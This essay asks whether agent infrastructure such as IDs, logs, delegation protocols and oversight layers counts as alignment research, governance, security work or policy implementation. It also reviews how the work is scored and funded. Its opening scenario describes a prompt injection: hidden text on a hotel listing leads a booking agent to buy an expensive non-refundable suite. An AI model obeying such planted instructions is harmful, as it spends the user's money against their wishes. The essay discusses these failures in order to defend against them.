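# Agent infrastructure as alignment research or policy implementation: judging its neglectedness, tractability and technical depth

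## What agent infrastructure is and how research priorities are scored

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world, such as running code, browsing or buying, with limited human supervision. Agent infrastructure is the set of shared systems and protocols outside agents that attribute their actions to someone, shape how they interact with others, and detect and remedy harm. Much of it has older counterparts, such as licence plates, the certificates that web browsers use to verify sites, and the right to dispute a fraudulent card payment. Researchers and funders disagree about whether building it counts as alignment research, governance, security engineering or policy implementation, and about how much funding it deserves.

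### A hotel booking that goes wrong

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange four days in Lisbon for under €900. The agent buys the flights and passes the hotel booking to a second agent, run by another company. The second agent opens a listing page in which somebody has hidden instructions, invisible to human visitors, for any AI system to book the most expensive suite on non-refundable terms. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The second agent books the suite. The next morning, the user finds a charge of €2,400, the hotel has a valid reservation, and each company's support desk can see only its own part of the transaction.

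An agent ID is a record that identifies a particular running agent and links to facts about it, such as who authorised it and for what. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) attached the ID to an "instance", roughly one user's session with a system, because two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them. In the Lisbon case, the hotel would hold the second agent's ID, which would link to the first agent's ID. An investigator could use these IDs to reach both companies and, with proper authority, the user. The access tokens that software now presents to online services do not allow this, since they do not identify an agent from one service to the next. The benefit of IDs may still be modest. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that if sub-agents made scam phone calls, police could instead trace IP addresses through internet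 providers, so IDs might only save them time.

The investigator can use an ID to find out whom to ask, but needs logs to learn what happened. The logs would record the pages each agent opened, the messages it exchanged and the payments it made. Logs from both companies could show that the order for the suite resulted from the listing page and not from anything the user or the first agent wrote. But the companies have to record the same kinds of event in compatible forms, and outsiders need a way to tell whether anyone has since edited the record. A logging standard is an agreed format and set of rules that would meet both needs.

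An interaction protocol is a set of agreed rules for exchanging messages between agents and tools, websites or other agents. Google's A2A protocol, for example, carries messages between agents over ordinary web connections. A protocol could also support delegation, which means giving an agent limited authority to act for someone, part of which it may pass on to other agents. In the Lisbon case, the protocol could send the limits of that authority ("€500, these four nights, refundable only") when the task is handed over, and the hotel's software could then refuse any booking outside them. That might have prevented the loss, whereas the ID and the logs mainly help in dealing with it afterwards.

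### Attribution, interaction and remedy

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, sorted such tools into nine kinds under three functions.

Attribution ties actions and other information to particular agents or people. It covers agent IDs, certification and identity binding, which means linking an agent or its actions to a legally recognised person or company. Binding need not make anyone's name public, because an intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, much as internet providers do now. Certification lets someone make, check and revoke claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, but it can be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and cite a 2009 study that found sites with its seal less trustworthy than sites without it.

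Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with others. Agent channels separate agent traffic from human traffic, so that a service under attack from a self-spreading malicious prompt can shut out agents and keep serving people. Oversight layers combine a monitor that flags questionable actions with an interface through which a person, or a trusted automated system, can stop them. An oversight layer might have paused the €2,400 payment. Interaction infrastructure also includes commitment devices, such as escrow, that hold agents to their agreements, and protocols for communication between agents.

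The remaining function, detection and remedy, includes incident reporting and rollbacks, which void or undo what an agent did. Two users might let their agents trade on the condition that the deal will be reversed if a neutral party finds that one agent manipulated the other. Rollbacks cannot undo physical harm, and if they are too easy to obtain, developers and users have less reason to supervise their agents.

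Logging is not one of the nine, but several of them rely on it. A certifier may need an agent's log to check a claim, and an incident report without a log rests mostly on testimony. The definition also excludes laws and the systems agents need to run, such as memory and cloud computing. Chan and colleagues compare the whole to road safety, which involves changing the driver's surroundings, as traffic lights do, as well as training the driver.

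They took no position on which kinds of infrastructure to build first. They observed that an agent ID is of little use until other parties recognise it, while an oversight layer or a rollback system helps even the first company to install one.

### The neighbouring fields

Alignment research, in the narrow sense used here, changes or examines a model so that it does what it should. In the Lisbon booking, an alignment researcher would try to train the second agent to ignore planted instructions. That would help, but it would not settle who is accountable for the agent. The Centre for the Governance of AI says in its summary of *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that alignment techniques cannot assure others that some human will be held accountable when a user tells an agent to break the law. Some people use "alignment" more broadly, which is partly why people disagree about whether agent infrastructure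 counts as alignment research.

Technical AI governance is technical work that makes rules and oversight for AI feasible or more effective. For example, an auditor who wants to certify that nobody has hijacked an agent would have to read the agent's log, including the user's private information. Developing a way to check the log without exposing its contents would be technical AI governance, and Chan and colleagues list this as an open problem.

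Policy implementation starts once a requirement has been agreed. For example, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Someone then has to decide what the notice looks like, which field of a message carries it and how a regulator checks that it was there. These decisions can be hard even though the aim is settled.

Standards bodies develop or publish technical specifications or guidance for others to adopt. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the internet's core protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains those of the web. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes guidance on subjects such as computer security. The W3C already hosts a group on web agents. Early choices in standards tend to last. The protocol that routes traffic between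 networks lets any network claim a route to any other, and in 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a version with verifiable routes.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare problems professionally, especially in the effective altruism movement, mostly use three factors. Importance is how much harm the world would avoid if someone solved the problem. Tractability is how much progress a given increase in resources would produce. Neglectedness is how few resources go to the problem now, or will go to it without further help. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed the scheme around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the funder that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, gave it a mathematical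 form in late 2014, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a version for general use.

In that form each factor is a ratio:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving the good that one more dollar does. The identity is trivially true, but it is useful because people can estimate the three ratios more easily than their product. Neglectedness equals one divided by the total work, as Cotton-Barratt explained in a 2016 talk. If a problem has received $10 million, one more dollar is an increase of one part in ten million.

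A little calculus shows when the formula becomes really convenient. Let V be the good done by solving the whole problem, R the resources spent so far, and f(R) the fraction of the problem that R has solved. The value of one more dollar is V times the slope of f, and multiplying and dividing by R gives the three factors again:

marginal value = V × f′(R) = V × [R × f′(R)] × [1/R]

Now suppose returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of resources solves the same further share of the problem. Then f(R) = a + T ln R for some constants a and T. The slope is T/R, the middle bracket is just T, and

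marginal value = V × T / R

In words, marginal value is proportional to importance times tractability, divided by the resources already spent. A field with ten times the spending offers a tenth of the value per extra dollar, if the other factors are equal. (80,000 Hours scores tractability as the share of the problem that a doubling would solve, which here is T ln 2, or about 0.69T.)

Cotton-Barratt derived the same three-factor form by a different argument in his 2014 essay *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He compared spending a dollar on research today with holding it for a year. If the extra dollar adds k/z to the chance of a solution this year, where z is total investment to date, and getting the solution a year sooner is worth B, then the benefit of spending it now is kB/z. He had not set out to reproduce the three-factor scheme and took the match as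 some evidence for it.

Cotton-Barratt's *Theory behind logarithmic returns* explains why returns might be logarithmic by imagining a field with many separate problems, whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude and have little to do with their benefits. If people solve the easy problems first, each tenfold increase in difficulty takes about ten times as much effort and yields about the same benefit. The pattern is approximate even in theory. In one simulation of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, returns after 1,000 units of effort should be a fifth of those after 200 under the logarithmic rule, but they were about a quarter when researchers in the model worked on every problem at once.

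The logarithmic rule is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field, and agent infrastructure is a young one. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that used counts of first-rate contributors as a rough proxy for progress, and found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields but something closer to a square root in new ones. Under a square-root rule, ten times the spending cuts the value of the next dollar by a factor of about three, not ten, so neglectedness matters less. The rule also fits poorly when spending achieves little until it passes a threshold. One commenter on the 2022 post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* called logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", to be dropped once the structure of a problem is known, and gave the example of Covid vaccines, where going from $1 million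 to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing. An ID scheme similarly achieves little until others recognise it. The logarithmic rule therefore suits research on agent infrastructure better than efforts to get it adopted.

Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate, but errors in it may matter less than expected. In Cotton-Barratt's model it equals p / ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. Because of the logarithm, tractability doesn't change the answer by much more than a factor of ten unless the problem is close to impossible or out of reach for now. The 2022 post makes a similar argument. If doubling resources typically solves 10% of a problem, then a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to get equally far, and few problems that people seriously consider are that intractable.

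80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and adds the scores instead of multiplying the factors. The organisation is reasonably confident in a ranking only when totals differ by four points or more, a hundredfold difference.

Such a score can change substantially depending on how the scorer measures spending and how broadly they define the problem. The formula above uses cumulative spending, while 80,000 Hours scores annual budgets. A field growing by 10% a year has spent about eleven times its current budget over its lifetime, and a field that doubles every year has spent only twice its budget, so two fields with equal budgets today can differ more than fivefold in R. On defining the problem, *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 post on back-of-the-envelope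 estimates of this kind, warns against taking importance from a broad problem and neglectedness from a narrow one. For example, a score is meaningless if it counts all the harm that AI agents might do but only the handful of people whose job title mentions agent IDs. Companies building login and payment systems for agents are also working on part of the problem, whatever their motives. Scorers can count such indirect effort in neglectedness or, as 80,000 Hours usually does, leave it out and lower the tractability score instead, but they need to use one of these methods.

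### Technical depth and the label

The formula does not include technical depth, the extent to which a project needs new technical results rather than known methods. Reviewers often score depth anyway, which is understandable in a research competition, where the money is meant to produce new results. But depth is an unreliable guide to how much good a dollar does. A deep project may be less tractable because nobody knows how to do it, while a project that relies on known methods may be very tractable. For example, the service Let's Encrypt automated the issuing of website security certificates using existing cryptography, and Chan and colleagues suggest it as a model for giving IDs to agents that people run themselves. Depth does help determine who can do the work and whether a research grant is a sensible way to pay for it.

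The classification affects who funds the work, who reviews it and who applies to do it. The money could come from an alignment fund, a governance programme, a company's security team or a public agency, each with its own criteria. In a proposal for an agent-ID scheme, a machine-learning researcher will look for a new result, a governance specialist will want to know which rule it makes enforceable, and a protocol engineer will ask whether two independent teams could build it from the specification and have their versions work together. The same proposal could fail with one of these reviewers and pass easily with another. An engineer who has spent ten years on login systems is unlikely to answer a call for alignment research, even if well suited to the job.

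## Whether it counts as alignment research

Whether agent infrastructure counts as alignment research depends mostly on whether alignment is defined by a method as well as a goal. It doesn't count if alignment means changing or examining the agent, but it does if alignment means whatever makes AI systems act as intended, a definition that also includes much other work.

### Narrow and broad definitions

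Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* gives a well-known narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant who tries hard and gets it wrong still counts as aligned. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?*, course material on AI safety, uses almost the same definition and treats alignment as one of several sub-problems of "making AI go well". On this view agent IDs are not alignment. An agent that carries an ID may behave better, but the ID does not change what the agent is trying to do. The research directions Anthropic recommends on its Alignment Science Blog also fit the narrow view. They include measuring a model's tendency to misbehave and working out what it is "thinking" when it produces an answer.

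Whether agent infrastructure counts as alignment research can depend on small differences in how alignment is defined. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement by AI scientists, observed that definitions of alignment are not all compatible and that much current research uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Read literally, that could include the hotel software in the Lisbon example that refuses any booking over €500, since "ensuring" doesn't specify a method. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as "Creating/modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", which excludes the hotel's software. The 2026 edition, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, discusses agent infrastructure under societal resilience, in the same chapter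 as incident response, and puts AI policy research out of scope. It therefore lists agent infrastructure as technical safety research without calling it alignment.

The main broad definition comes from *AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji and colleagues (2023). It divides the field into forward alignment (training systems to be aligned) and backward alignment (gathering evidence about how aligned they are and governing them accordingly). Backward alignment covers certification, oversight layers and incident reporting, but also audits and safety regulation. A reviewer who adopts this definition therefore can't use the word "alignment" to distinguish a machine-learning project from a legal one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) accepts the split and includes monitoring and governance controls in backward alignment, but analyzes only forward methods.

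Another broad use of "alignment" applies the word to groups of agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) has a section called "Alignment: from the Individual to the System" and proposes constraints that operate while agents interact across a network of humans and AIs. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) describes designing the institutions through which agents cooperate as part of the alignment challenge. Work on communication protocols and commitment devices would then be alignment work almost by definition. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also starts from the observation that individually aligned systems can form a harmful collective, but concludes that alignment is not enough, even when extended to whole collectives. The dispute is about vocabulary, since both sides think somebody has to work on how agents interact.

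Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objects to classifying research by whether it counts as alignment. In *defining alignment research*, he argues that alignment is primarily a property of AIs, and that extending the term to research causes trouble because nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will be good for. Researchers also disagree about which effects would be good, since they disagree about the threats. He suggests judging the research itself by whether it deals with worst-case rather than average-case behaviour, and whether it tries to understand a model's cognition as well as its behaviour. Much of agent infrastructure is built for worst cases, such as a hijacked agent, but it does not try to understand a model's cognition. Ngo ends by saying that he promotes "worst-case and/or cognitivist AI research", which leaves open whether agent infrastructure qualifies.

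### Chan's argument to alignment researchers

Alan Chan, lead author on the agent IDs and agent infrastructure papers, made the case for this work to alignment researchers in his Alignment Workshop talk, *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*. He starts by defining alignment narrowly, as "changing the behavior of the agent itself". His examples are training agents to follow instructions and using interpretability to look inside models for problems to fix. He calls alignment work necessary but gives two reasons why it may not be enough.

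Chan argues that there should be a backup plan for agents that turn out to be misaligned, for two reasons. First, good behaviour in training may not generalise to deployment, where agents will carry out long tasks among many other parties, in situations that developers cannot foresee. Second, competition may push a company to weaken its safeguards or release a system before it is safe enough, even if better methods exist.

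The plan relies on the fact that a chatbot affects the world through what its users do with its answers, whereas an agent has to act. To scam somebody, for example, an agent must contact the victim and arrange for money or bank details to change hands. If everyone it approached refused to deal with it, it would have no effect. Changing the environment is therefore a second way to influence what agents do, and Chan calls the tools for this agent infrastructure. For example, a website could use anti-bot software to turn away every agent without a valid ID, so that the agents it admits could be traced to whoever is behind them.

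Infrastructure works as a backup only if counterparties recognise the agent as an agent, and a person answering a scam call may not. Chan says that enforcement is an important open question. Competition that leads a developer to skimp on training may also lead it to skimp on IDs. Infrastructure has some advantage here, though, because banks, hotels and online platforms lose money when agents misbehave, and they can demand an ID whether or not the developer would have offered one. Whether the backup would hold against a capable misaligned agent that is trying to get round it depends on the threat model.

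Chan argued at the workshop that people who worry about misaligned agents have a reason to build infrastructure. This can be true under any definition of alignment research, and he did not say that infrastructure was alignment research. Anyone who cites the talk in a grant application as evidence that agent IDs are alignment work has therefore misread it.

### Three other classifications

Agent infrastructure probably fits technical AI governance better than any other existing field. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, including Chan, 2024) distinguishes that field from safety and alignment because it is "not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems". The problems it lists already include outside access to user logs, audits that others can verify, and the detection of adversarial attacks on deployed systems.

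The term "governance" suits IDs, certification and incident reporting better than it suits plain messaging. One could object that a protocol that lets a travel agent pass a task to a hotel-booking agent is commerce, not governance. Reuel and colleagues define governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, including informal norms. That definition can cover a messaging protocol, but only by treating nearly any arrangement between two companies as governance. One could also object that an oversight layer that stops a €2,400 payment improves safety directly, which Reuel and colleagues put out of scope. But they make an exception for safety measures that also support governance, and a record of who approved the payment would do that.

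The case for calling the work security engineering is simpler. The IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working document and not a standard, sets out to apply existing standards "rather than defining new protocols". The July 2026 version has a section headed "Agents are workloads". A workload is any running software that needs credentials, so on this account a company can identify an agent much as it identifies its other programs, and only some areas need novel work. An IETF working group has since replaced the document with its own draft.

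Two position papers extend the claim from identity to safety. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules in the system around it. It explains how established principles could have prevented eleven real attacks on agents. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) draws on network security in the same way, for example by giving each component only the access it needs. In the Lisbon case, a payment card that declined anything above €500 would have been enough, without making the second agent harder to fool.

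The best objection is that agents break assumptions the old methods depend on. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and found five gaps that "more engineering effort alone will not close". One is that OAuth, the standard that lets an app act on a person's account, handles a single delegation well but does not cover a chain of them. Another is that a credential can establish what an agent is but not what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) identifies a more mundane problem: limiting a program to the access it needs requires someone to write down what it needs. Ordinary software has a developer who can do this, but an agent may have only a user who typed a request in plain English and knows nothing about security.

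Security researchers can reply that the work still belongs to their field. Both position papers list unsolved research problems, and security has always included research. That reply seems to me only partly right if "engineering" means applying known methods, as many grant reviewers understand it. Much agent infrastructure can fairly be called security, and some of it ordinary engineering. Otsuka and colleagues have shown that current standards leave gaps, but not that standards work could never fill them.

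The case for treating agent infrastructure as policy implementation is strongest where a requirement already exists, such as the AI Act's disclosure rule. According to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, the key challenges are developing and standardising protocols, whose effectiveness depends on adoption across the industry.

But for most agent infrastructure there is no policy to implement yet. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents and no federal law on AI identity in the United States. Chan and colleagues call infrastructure a "platform for policies and norms", and note that tying an agent to a person does not settle who should pay for the harm the agent does. On their account, the tools come first and lawmakers can then make use of them. Standards bodies and large platforms also set requirements without waiting for a legislature,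 so individual projects can reach the stage of implementing policy, but "policy implementation" is a poor description of the field as a whole.

These categories also overlap. Reuel and colleagues count turning legal requirements into technical standards as part of technical AI governance, so a single agent-ID scheme could be governance, security and policy implementation at once.

### Three questions for classifying a project

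It is easier to classify a project than the whole field. Three questions do most of the work:

1. What is unknown at the start? It might be how a model behaves, whether a system can resist a certain attacker, what evidence a regulator could check, or merely what a group of companies will agree to.
2. What would count as a result? It might be a measurement, a proof, a specification that independent teams can build from, or a clause in a published standard.
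3. Who must act for it to matter? It might be the developers who train models, the services that deal with agents, a regulator or a committee.

A project is alignment research in the narrow sense if it investigates something unknown about the model, and if the developers who train the model must act on the result. A study of whether agents take fewer harmful actions when they know they carry an ID would come close, even though its subject is infrastructure. If parts of a project would be classified differently, a reviewer should split the project up.

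One example is a proof about revocation, the withdrawal of authority from an agent. Suppose every credential lasts ten minutes and each agent can issue a fresh one to the next agent in a chain. The user cuts off the first agent just after its credential was renewed. Just before that credential expires, the first agent issues a new one to the second, which later does the same for a third. The third agent can go on acting until almost thirty minutes after the user revoked the first agent's authority. In general, with credential lifetime L and a chain of n agents, the delay before revocation takes full effect can approach n × L. A rule that no credential may outlast the one it came from limits the delay to L.

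That much is arithmetic, and a project that stopped there would only apply known methods. A harder project would be to find out whether any scheme can guarantee a delay below a set limit when some agents are hijacked, some messages arrive late and the companies involved share no central authority. A proof would count as a result, and so would an attack showing that the guarantee fails. Other researchers can check either one straight away, but protocol designers and online services must adopt the scheme before anyone is safer. This is security research, and it would also be technical AI governance if a regulator's power to shut down an agent depended on it. It would not settle when a certificate ought to be revoked, which Chan and colleagues list as an open question, partly because claims about an agent's future behaviour may go out of date as the agent runs.

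The main unknown in designing a log format is usually which events the parties need to record and are willing to record. The work produces a specification that lets two teams write logs an investigator can read together, and the companies running agents must then use it. Most of this is standards work, or policy implementation if a law requires the logs, but parts of it can be research. For example, somebody could stage a hundred incidents like the Lisbon booking, give investigators the logs, and measure how often they trace the charge to the hidden instructions. This would test whether the format captures enough to find a cause, and a poor score would be as informative as a good one. A reviewer could fund that experiment as research and judge the drafting of the format by whether companies are likely to adopt it.

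Serving on a standards committee doesn't resolve technical unknowns. The uncertainty is about what the other members will accept. Success would mean getting a better clause into the standard or keeping a bad one out, and it would matter only if companies then followed the standard. This work is policy implementation when the requirement is already settled and closer to advocacy when it isn't. At most, it counts as research under the broadest of the definitions above. It could still be the most valuable of the three, given how long early choices in internet protocols have lasted.

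### Whether the label should affect priority

The formula for marginal value is V × T / R. Renaming a project changes neither the harm it would prevent (V) nor how much progress a dollar buys (T), but it can skew a reviewer's estimate of R. A reviewer who thinks of a log format as alignment may compare it with spending on alignment, and one who thinks of it as security may compare it with the whole security industry. In both cases, R should be the resources going to the problem that the log format would solve.

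If nobody can predict the effects of individual projects, as Ngo argues, a funder needs some general rule for choosing among them, which is a reasonable argument for paying attention to categories. But the rules he proposes concern how the research works, and a funder can check for a worst-case focus without first deciding whether the project counts as alignment research. When a commenter on his post proposed defining alignment research by the researcher's goals, Ngo replied that grants, workshop invitations and mentoring would then go to people who profess the right motives. The commenter eventually agreed that grantmakers should ask whether the proposed work seems useful for alignment, whatever its author intends.

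Calling infrastructure "alignment" may even hide one of the better reasons to fund it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines whether safety methods fail together, and it treats the approaches it sets aside as promising because they are so different from training. Suppose training leaves 10% of attempted harmful actions unprevented and an ID requirement would stop half of a typical batch. If the two fail independently, 5% get through. If the agents that slip past training are also the ones that can forge or avoid IDs, the figure stays near 10%. The value of the ID requirement depends on how much its failures differ from those of training, and a reviewer who classes both as alignment may not think to check this.

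A fund set up to study models can reasonably treat a payment protocol as ineligible, because its budget categories exist to protect work that might otherwise lose out to projects with obvious commercial backers. The same funder could still think the protocol is worth more per dollar than anything in its alignment portfolio, and pay for it from another budget.

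## What funders pay for and what they exclude

Several funders have invited proposals on agent infrastructure since late 2024, mostly under headings such as agent security, multi-agent safety or open-source software rather than alignment. Each funder screens proposals differently, and an applicant's country, legal status or timetable can matter as much as the idea.

### The AI Safety Fund's call of December 2024

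Leading AI developers and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. Its *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on verifying and evaluating AI agents, was open from 16 December 2024 to 31 January 2025. Under one strand, "agent governance infrastructure", the fund sought cryptographic protocols to establish and manage persistent agent identities, and ways to detect tampering with identity systems. It listed *IDs for AI Systems* as relevant reading for that strand. Under another strand, it sought systems that track where a deployed agent came from and which changes to it were authorised.

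Budgets could not exceed $500,000, and projects could not last more than a year. A year is long enough to design a protocol and attack it, but probably not to get it approved by a standards body. Academic labs, non-profits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could all apply if their work applied directly to frontier models. The eight criteria were impact, feasibility, relevance, peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. Impact included whether anyone could use the results in practice. None of the criteria covered whether a company would do the work anyway.

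The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that together received more than $5 million. The Fund chose them from over 100 proposals to this call and others on biosecurity and cybersecurity. No project title mentions agent identity. The closest are the Institute for Decentralized AI's project on decentralised oversight of multi-agent networks and a University of Toronto study of how sanctions regulate groups of agents. The Fund may have received few proposals on identity, or weak ones, and a project with a broader title may include identity work. But naming a topic in a call doesn't guarantee it funding.

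The Meridian Institute, which managed the Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took over the Fund and plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

### The joint call of 2026

The most detailed call on the subject opened on 11 June 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced a research fund of up to $10 million, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that supports research on cooperation in AI, Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder, and ARIA is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The call concerns agents that different parties deploy and that interact on shared systems,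 as the two companies' agents did in the Lisbon booking. It covers testbeds, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight and control.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* funds projects lasting one to two years in two tiers. Tier 1 offers up to $300,000 for exploratory research, pilot studies or focused technical investigations. Tier 2 offers $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative projects. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at the top of Tier 2 or 33 at the top of Tier 1. The funders have not said how they will divide it among the four areas, so the share for infrastructure is unknown.

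The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Strengthening Agent Infrastructure* describes the strand that matters most here. It asks applicants to stress-test and strengthen existing systems, because it considers replacing entrenched protocols less tractable. It gives Google's A2A as an example of a protocol from a field that tends to put utility ahead of security, so Google is helping to pay for tests of its own protocol. The strand seeks four kinds of work:

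- Identity: what agent IDs require in current deployments, including how to update or revoke an ID when someone has copied, modified or merged the agent that holds it.
- Verification: ways for agents to prove facts about their properties, authority and outputs, if necessary without revealing sensitive details.
- Accountability: reputation systems that are hard to game, records of incidents across many agents, and procedures for resolving disputes.
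- Commitments and delegation: ways to make credible promises without an outside enforcer, to narrow the authority passed to another agent, and to revoke it verifiably.

The full agenda in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* has no separate area for logging. It puts methods for logging information across many agents under testbeds, and tools for tracing a failure through a chain of delegation under oversight. A project on shared logs could fit either area, or the infrastructure strand's work on incidents. Proposals may span several areas, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidance on Research Areas* says the funders will prioritize depth over breadth.

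Reviewers consider a proposal's fit with the agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, team and cost, along with any considerations specific to the funder that ends up paying. They also use an unusual criterion, "philanthropic fit", to judge whether a "clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes companies unlikely to solve the problem.

This criterion makes a kind of neglectedness part of the score, and it concerns the future as much as the present. A proposal to work on revoking agent IDs should score badly if hotels and banks will soon pay for a product that does it, even if few people work on it today. A way for competing companies to warn each other about hijacked agents might score better, since each company would prefer the others to bear the cost.

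The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists ten exclusions. The first is single-agent safety, which includes the alignment, interpretability and oversight of individual agents as well as defences against prompt injection. In the Lisbon case, the call would not fund training the second agent to ignore hidden instructions. The exclusion is partly a way of dividing up the work and does not mean that the funders think single-agent safety is less valuable. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a separate research agenda from Schmidt Sciences, one of the partners, is largely about misalignment in individual models.

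The call also excludes purely conceptual, philosophical or policy-oriented work with no technical element or plausible path to implementation, as well as research that focuses on advocating a particular policy or law. It excludes commercial product development, though open tools are welcome, and a company may join a project but not lead it. It also excludes the "naive application" of existing solutions, which covers proposals that apply standard identity or reputation systems to agents without addressing how agents differ, such as how easily they can be copied.

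The call also excludes solutions in which a single party controls all the agents. This probably rules out an oversight layer that a company installs to watch only its own agents, although Chan and colleagues count it as agent infrastructure. The call excludes "toy systems" too, meaning proposals that do not engage with frontier-model agents under realistic conditions. The infrastructure strand is still open to theoretical work on protocols. A proof that revocation takes effect within a set time would fit, but the applicant would have to explain how the result applies to agents people really use.

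Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders expected to notify applicants in autumn 2026. They do not appear to have published any awards by early December, so it is too early to tell how strictly they apply these rules.

### Coefficient Giving's calls

Coefficient Giving spends far more on AI safety than the joint call will, but it has not named agent infrastructure in its open calls. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, included technical AI governance as one of six subject areas, with examples such as compute governance, model evaluations, security for model weights, standards for AI developers and "privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms". The last of these could include a way to check an agent's log without exposing the user's data. Elsewhere in the call, Coefficient Giving mentions incident reporting protocols for frontier companies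 and a database of AI incidents.

Coefficient Giving's main criterion was the size of the harm. It wanted work likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI, and it would consider exceptional proposals outside the six areas if they met that test. A proposal for agent IDs would fail if its case rested on fraudulent hotel bookings, but it might pass if the applicant could show that IDs would help find and stop agents that have escaped their developers' control.

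Reviewers first looked at the applicant's theory of change (how the project would reduce catastrophic risk), track record and strategic judgement. They later looked at project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Anyone could apply, including people in industry.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set aside roughly $40 million for five months of technical research grants in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), typically between $50,000 and $5 million each. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, with a grace period for late ones. The request listed 21 research areas, from jailbreaks to interpretability benchmarks, and none was agent infrastructure. The nearest was control evaluations, which test whether AIs could get around systems meant to constrain and monitor them. An oversight layer could have fit under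 that heading, but an ID format would have been hard to justify.

Open Philanthropy said that its choices were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and were not meant to identify the most important work. It also expected to fund some research outside the 21 listed areas, while giving priority to applications within them. Agent infrastructure's absence from the list therefore should not be read as a low ranking.

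Some alignment funders use a broader definition of alignment research. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first grants from the Alignment Project, a UK-led fund that has reached £27 million. It defines the field as asking how to "build and deploy" AI that follows human intent and remains under human oversight and control. A generous reading of deployment and oversight could include agent infrastructure, though the definition does not mention agent IDs or protocols.

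### Two public agencies and a smaller funder

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) treats agent protocols as open-source software that needs institutions to look after it. Its letter to researchers, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent Ecosystems*, is dated 20 February 2026, according to *NSF Wants to Fund the Protocols That Make AI Agents Talk* (Cummings, 2026). The letter invites proposals on topics including identity verification, authorisation, safe message formats and "end-to-end auditability". It compares agent protocols to TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, which early US government funding made possible. It does not mention catastrophic risk or require applicants to show that the market would neglect their work.

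The money comes from PESOSE, an existing programme for secure open-source ecosystems. NJIT's *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)*, a university's summary of the programme, lists an estimated $40 million for 40 to 60 awards. About 30 awards are capped at $300,000 and about 20 at $1.5 million, with deadlines on 1 September 2026 and 2 March 2027. Agent protocol projects compete with every other kind of open-source project for this money. The programme also aims to turn existing research products into lasting ecosystems, so a project with working software and some users is probably a better fit than one with only a theorem to prove.

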